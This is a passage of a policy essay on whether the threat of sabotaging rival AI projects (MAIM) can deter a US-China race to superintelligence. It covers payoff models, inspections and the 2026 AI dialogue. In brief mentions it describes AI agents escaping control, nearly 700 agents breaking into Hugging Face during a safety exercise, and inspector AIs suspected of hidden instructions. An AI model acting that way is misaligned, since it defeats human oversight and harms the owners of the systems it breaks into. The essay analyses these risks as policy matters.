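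Another critic, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on earlier lines if a recursion proved faster. An earlier line would leave more time to respond, but states would find it harder to defend because it would forbid more work that companies regard as normal.

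They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This shows that a vague threat can deter an act that offers little benefit in peacetime. But each step of AI progress brings money and military advantages, so states would be much more tempted to continue despite a vague threat.

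### When sabotage only delays

The objection that sabotage delays a project by only months or a few years is more damaging than it first appears. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rival sabotages its project. The threat of sabotage therefore gives a state little reason not to try.

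*Against racing to AGI* gives payoffs for the race as supporters of racing see it. If neither state races, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced than that both did.

Now suppose the state that is not racing sabotages a lone racer with probability p. If the sabotage only restores the balance, the racer falls back to 3, and it can expect:

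4 × (1 − p) + 3 × p

Suppose a state gets 3 if it does not race, 4 if it races and succeeds, and 3 if it races and is sabotaged. Racing then has an expected payoff above 3 unless sabotage is certain, so the threat does not deter. If sabotage instead leaves the racer with only 1, because it has also wasted money and made an enemy, the expected payoff is 4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p, where p is the probability of sabotage. That falls below 3 once p exceeds one third. A threat to sabotage therefore works much better if the racer would lose something besides the project.

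The size of the prize matters just as much. If a state believes winning is worth 100 instead of 4, p must exceed about 98 percent to deter it. So the belief that superintelligence brings total power, which gives rivals their reason to attack, also makes the leading state harder to deter. Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem because neither side expects a nuclear war to make it better off.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state might race despite the threat of sabotage, but argue that the threat would still be useful. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. It might choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. And if it fortified its sites and refused to negotiate, everyone would know what it intended. They want MAIM to last only a few years, until states can verify an agreement, and a delay of a year or two could be long enough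 to get there if governments used the time.

### Threatening a nuclear power

A threat of sabotage works only if the target believes the rival would carry it out. China would have to weigh the danger of American AI against the danger of American retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack, and they think Chinese leaders might rather risk domination than nuclear war.

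Both sides of the debate rely on the same American policy. Hendrycks and Khoja use it to argue that a vague threat can deter, while Wildeford and Delaney use it to argue that the United States could deter the saboteur. If the policy is as effective as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, it should also discourage China from escalating very far.

Historical evidence gives more support to the doubters. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, even though China had not yet tested a bomb. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over work that looks harmless. But they add that either might risk war if the other's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

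Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change in the same direction. They regard a bid for total dominance as an act of aggression, which would make sabotage self-defence. Today most governments see a training run as legitimate business and would see a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. A dramatic demonstration of AI's military power might change that, though perhaps too late for the threat of sabotage to prevent anything.

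For now, threats of mild action against a rival's AI program are believable but do little to deter it. States already spy on each other's laboratories, and this has not stopped the race. More severe threats could have a stronger effect, but it is hard to believe that a state would carry them out.

### Pressure to strike first

Arnold fears a spiral in which each state expects to be attacked once it seems close to superintelligence, and so concludes that it should attack its rival first. Early attacks also cause the longest delays, which adds to the pressure to attack early.

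However, sabotage lacks one important cause of such spirals, the incentive to strike first. A nuclear first strike is tempting if it can destroy the weapons that would be used in reply. Destroying a data centre leaves the victim's missiles and most of its hackers in place, so the victim can still destroy the attacker's data centres. Such an exchange might not change the balance of computing power. If the United States and China each destroyed 90 percent of the other's chips, the ratio between their stocks would stay the same.

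The attacker might accept that result if it only wanted to postpone superintelligence. A state with no other option left is the greater danger. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their models. MAIM is thus most stable while sabotage and theft remain fairly easy, but American laboratories are trying to make both harder.

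### Threats by small states

Hendrycks and colleagues had superpowers in mind, but by their reasoning a project is at risk if any rival finds it intolerable. More rivals make an attack more likely. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of attacking in a given year, the risk of at least one attack that year would be about 10 percent with two rivals and about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰) with ten. Having more rivals would also make the threat less useful for bargaining, since the leader could not satisfy ten governments with different demands.

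A small state usually has little AI to lose, so the "mutual" part of MAIM does not apply. The leader would have to threaten the state's economy, armed forces or rulers instead. That is easier than punishing China, because most small states have no nuclear weapons. A small state's threat of sabotage is therefore believable mainly when the state is desperate or already at war, as Iran was when it struck Amazon's data centres. North Korea is an exception, since its nuclear weapons protect it from much of the punishment.

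Reach is a bigger limitation. Iran can hit the Emirates but not Tennessee, so its threats can influence where American companies build abroad and how much they pay for insurance and protection, but the companies can still train their most important models at home. Cyberattacks aren't limited by distance, but a small state is less likely to have the skill to disrupt a well-guarded laboratory.

Poor intelligence makes these threats less precise. A small state can find large data centres on satellite maps, but it may not know which ones train frontier models. It might react to a politician's boast, or attack an ordinary cloud site because it could reach that target. The leading state can't avoid such an attack by restraining its most dangerous project if the attacker can't tell that project from the rest.

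Some small states have better leverage than an attack because they host clusters. A host government could seize a cluster or cut its power without missiles or an intelligence service. The United Arab Emirates will have this option with OpenAI's site, though it would lose a great deal by using it.

### Guaranteed access and a share of the gains

A leader can also try to reduce the reasons for attacking. By the test used earlier, an attack is worthwhile when the danger it removes outweighs the harm it brings to the attacker. If the leader shares access to its models or some of its profits, the trailing state is in less danger from falling behind economically, and an attack would do it more harm because it would lose those benefits.

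Access does little to ease military fears, because a leader would be unlikely to share models that could design weapons to defeat it. A promise of a fixed number of chips would also lose value as the technology advances, as quickly as a stockpile does. A guaranteed share of the leader's new capacity would not lose value this way, but no government has offered China anything like it. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

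The trailing state mainly worries that the leader will withdraw access once it no longer needs goodwill. The US government cut off even Australia's security agencies at short notice in June 2026. A leader prefers to rent out computing power because it can stop at any time, which is also why its customers distrust the arrangement. A guarantee is more believable when breaking it would hurt both sides. The planned Emirati site comes closest to such a guarantee, since OpenAI would lose a large cluster if relations broke down.

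### Checks on how chips are used

Inspections would address the suspicion that a rival is secretly building something dangerous. A state could use them to show that its data centres were serving customers, not running a recursion, which would prevent some false alarms.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest protecting commercial and military secrets with AI inspectors, which would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility complied. They also mention joint off-switches, which would let states halt projects together. Hendrycks and Khoja say later work on verification is at an early stage but promising. Arnold objects that states cannot build a deterrence regime on tools that may arrive too late.

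A trailing state would have particular reason to distrust an AI inspector that the leader had helped train. The trailing state might suspect that the inspector had hidden instructions its own engineers lacked the skill to find.

The size of the American lead makes checking harder too. Of the chips sold by the end of 2025, the United States had the equivalent of about 14.4 million H100s. If inspectors missed 5 percent of that, they would miss the equivalent of 720,000 H100s, more than SpaceXAI was using to develop frontier models. The same error in China, which had the equivalent of about 2 million, would hide about 100,000. Beijing would therefore need far more thorough inspections than Washington would to feel equally safe. It might also worry that a full list of its data centres would be used to target them.

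### A declared response to sabotage

The United States could make attacks less attractive by announcing in advance that it would punish them. Gekker and colleagues say that no office is yet responsible for writing such a policy. They propose a detailed, mostly secret internal plan and a shorter public statement that leaves some room for judgement. Responses might include economic sanctions and diplomatic penalties, in proportion to the attack.

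A declared response would remove the belief that sabotage carries little risk. In the earlier example, a covert act was worth 6 to a calm state and 24 to a frightened one, and either could expect to lose 2 by it. If the declared response raised the expected loss to 10, the calm state would stop, but the frightened one would still have a net gain of 14. A declared response is therefore best suited to preventing opportunistic theft and sabotage.

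It also conflicts with MAIM, which needs the leader's project to remain vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney describe a more hardline alternative in which Washington commits to massive retaliation, fortifies its data centres and hides its progress. They admit this is risky but do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. A trailing state could easily think the policy was meant to protect a bid for dominance. It might also fear that Washington would use a doubtful accusation of sabotage as a pretext.

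Another danger, according to Gekker and colleagues, is that publicly declaring AI systems vital would draw attention to their value and their weakness. A modest declaration backed by better security probably carries less of this risk than a threat of massive retaliation.

### Slower development by agreement

Slower development would remove the fear of a sudden shift in power, which is the main cause of preventive war in bargaining theory.

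Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would last, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to enforce an agreement. Enforcement is probably MAIM's most useful role, since breaking a specific agreement would be a much clearer trigger for sabotage than a rival becoming too powerful.

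The risks of racing may also make an agreement easier to reach than it would be under the simple payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is in nobody's interest, partly because the winner could lose control of its own AI. Suppose any race carries a 30 percent chance of a disaster worth 0. Racing alone is then worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But if the other state races, racing too is still worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, while holding back is worth 0. So each state would race unless it trusted the other to hold back.

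A trailing state has an extra reason to distrust a pause, because one that left chip production alone would preserve the American lead while making a breakout faster. If compute grew 2.5-fold in a year, a training run that would have taken 100 days could take 40. China would want limits on chips as well, which would require Washington to give up its greatest advantage. American politicians could also call any deal made under threat a surrender to blackmail, as Wildeford and Delaney warn.

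### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, mostly about accidents and third parties. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to open an official dialogue, and Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that at their Washington summit in September, the two leaders agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Washington calls the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue.

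According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the September agreement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents it covered or what the two sides would tell each other. Bessent said later talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

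Runaway agents are a practical starting point for the AI incident channel that the US and China are planning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an agent breaking into computers in the other country (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo added that both governments would first have to require their companies to report such incidents, and then agree on how serious one must be before they warned each other.

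A working channel between the two governments could stop one from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But a government could also use the channel to blame deliberate sabotage on an escaped AI agent. A warning would need to include technical evidence for the other side to believe it.

In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the dialogue was under way and that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. It is unclear whether the formal round planned for November took place. Bessent told CNBC that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In its official account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough,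 according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

The agreement on military decisions extends one from 2024, when Xi and President Biden said that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It covers how armed forces use AI but does not limit how capable the AI may become, so it does not address the fear of a decisive lead. Neither government has publicly described a red line for AI development, offered inspections or said how it would respond to sabotage. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington moved away from cooperation on access to chips with its new rule on rented computing.

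A broader agreement looks unlikely soon. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for either side to accept limits.
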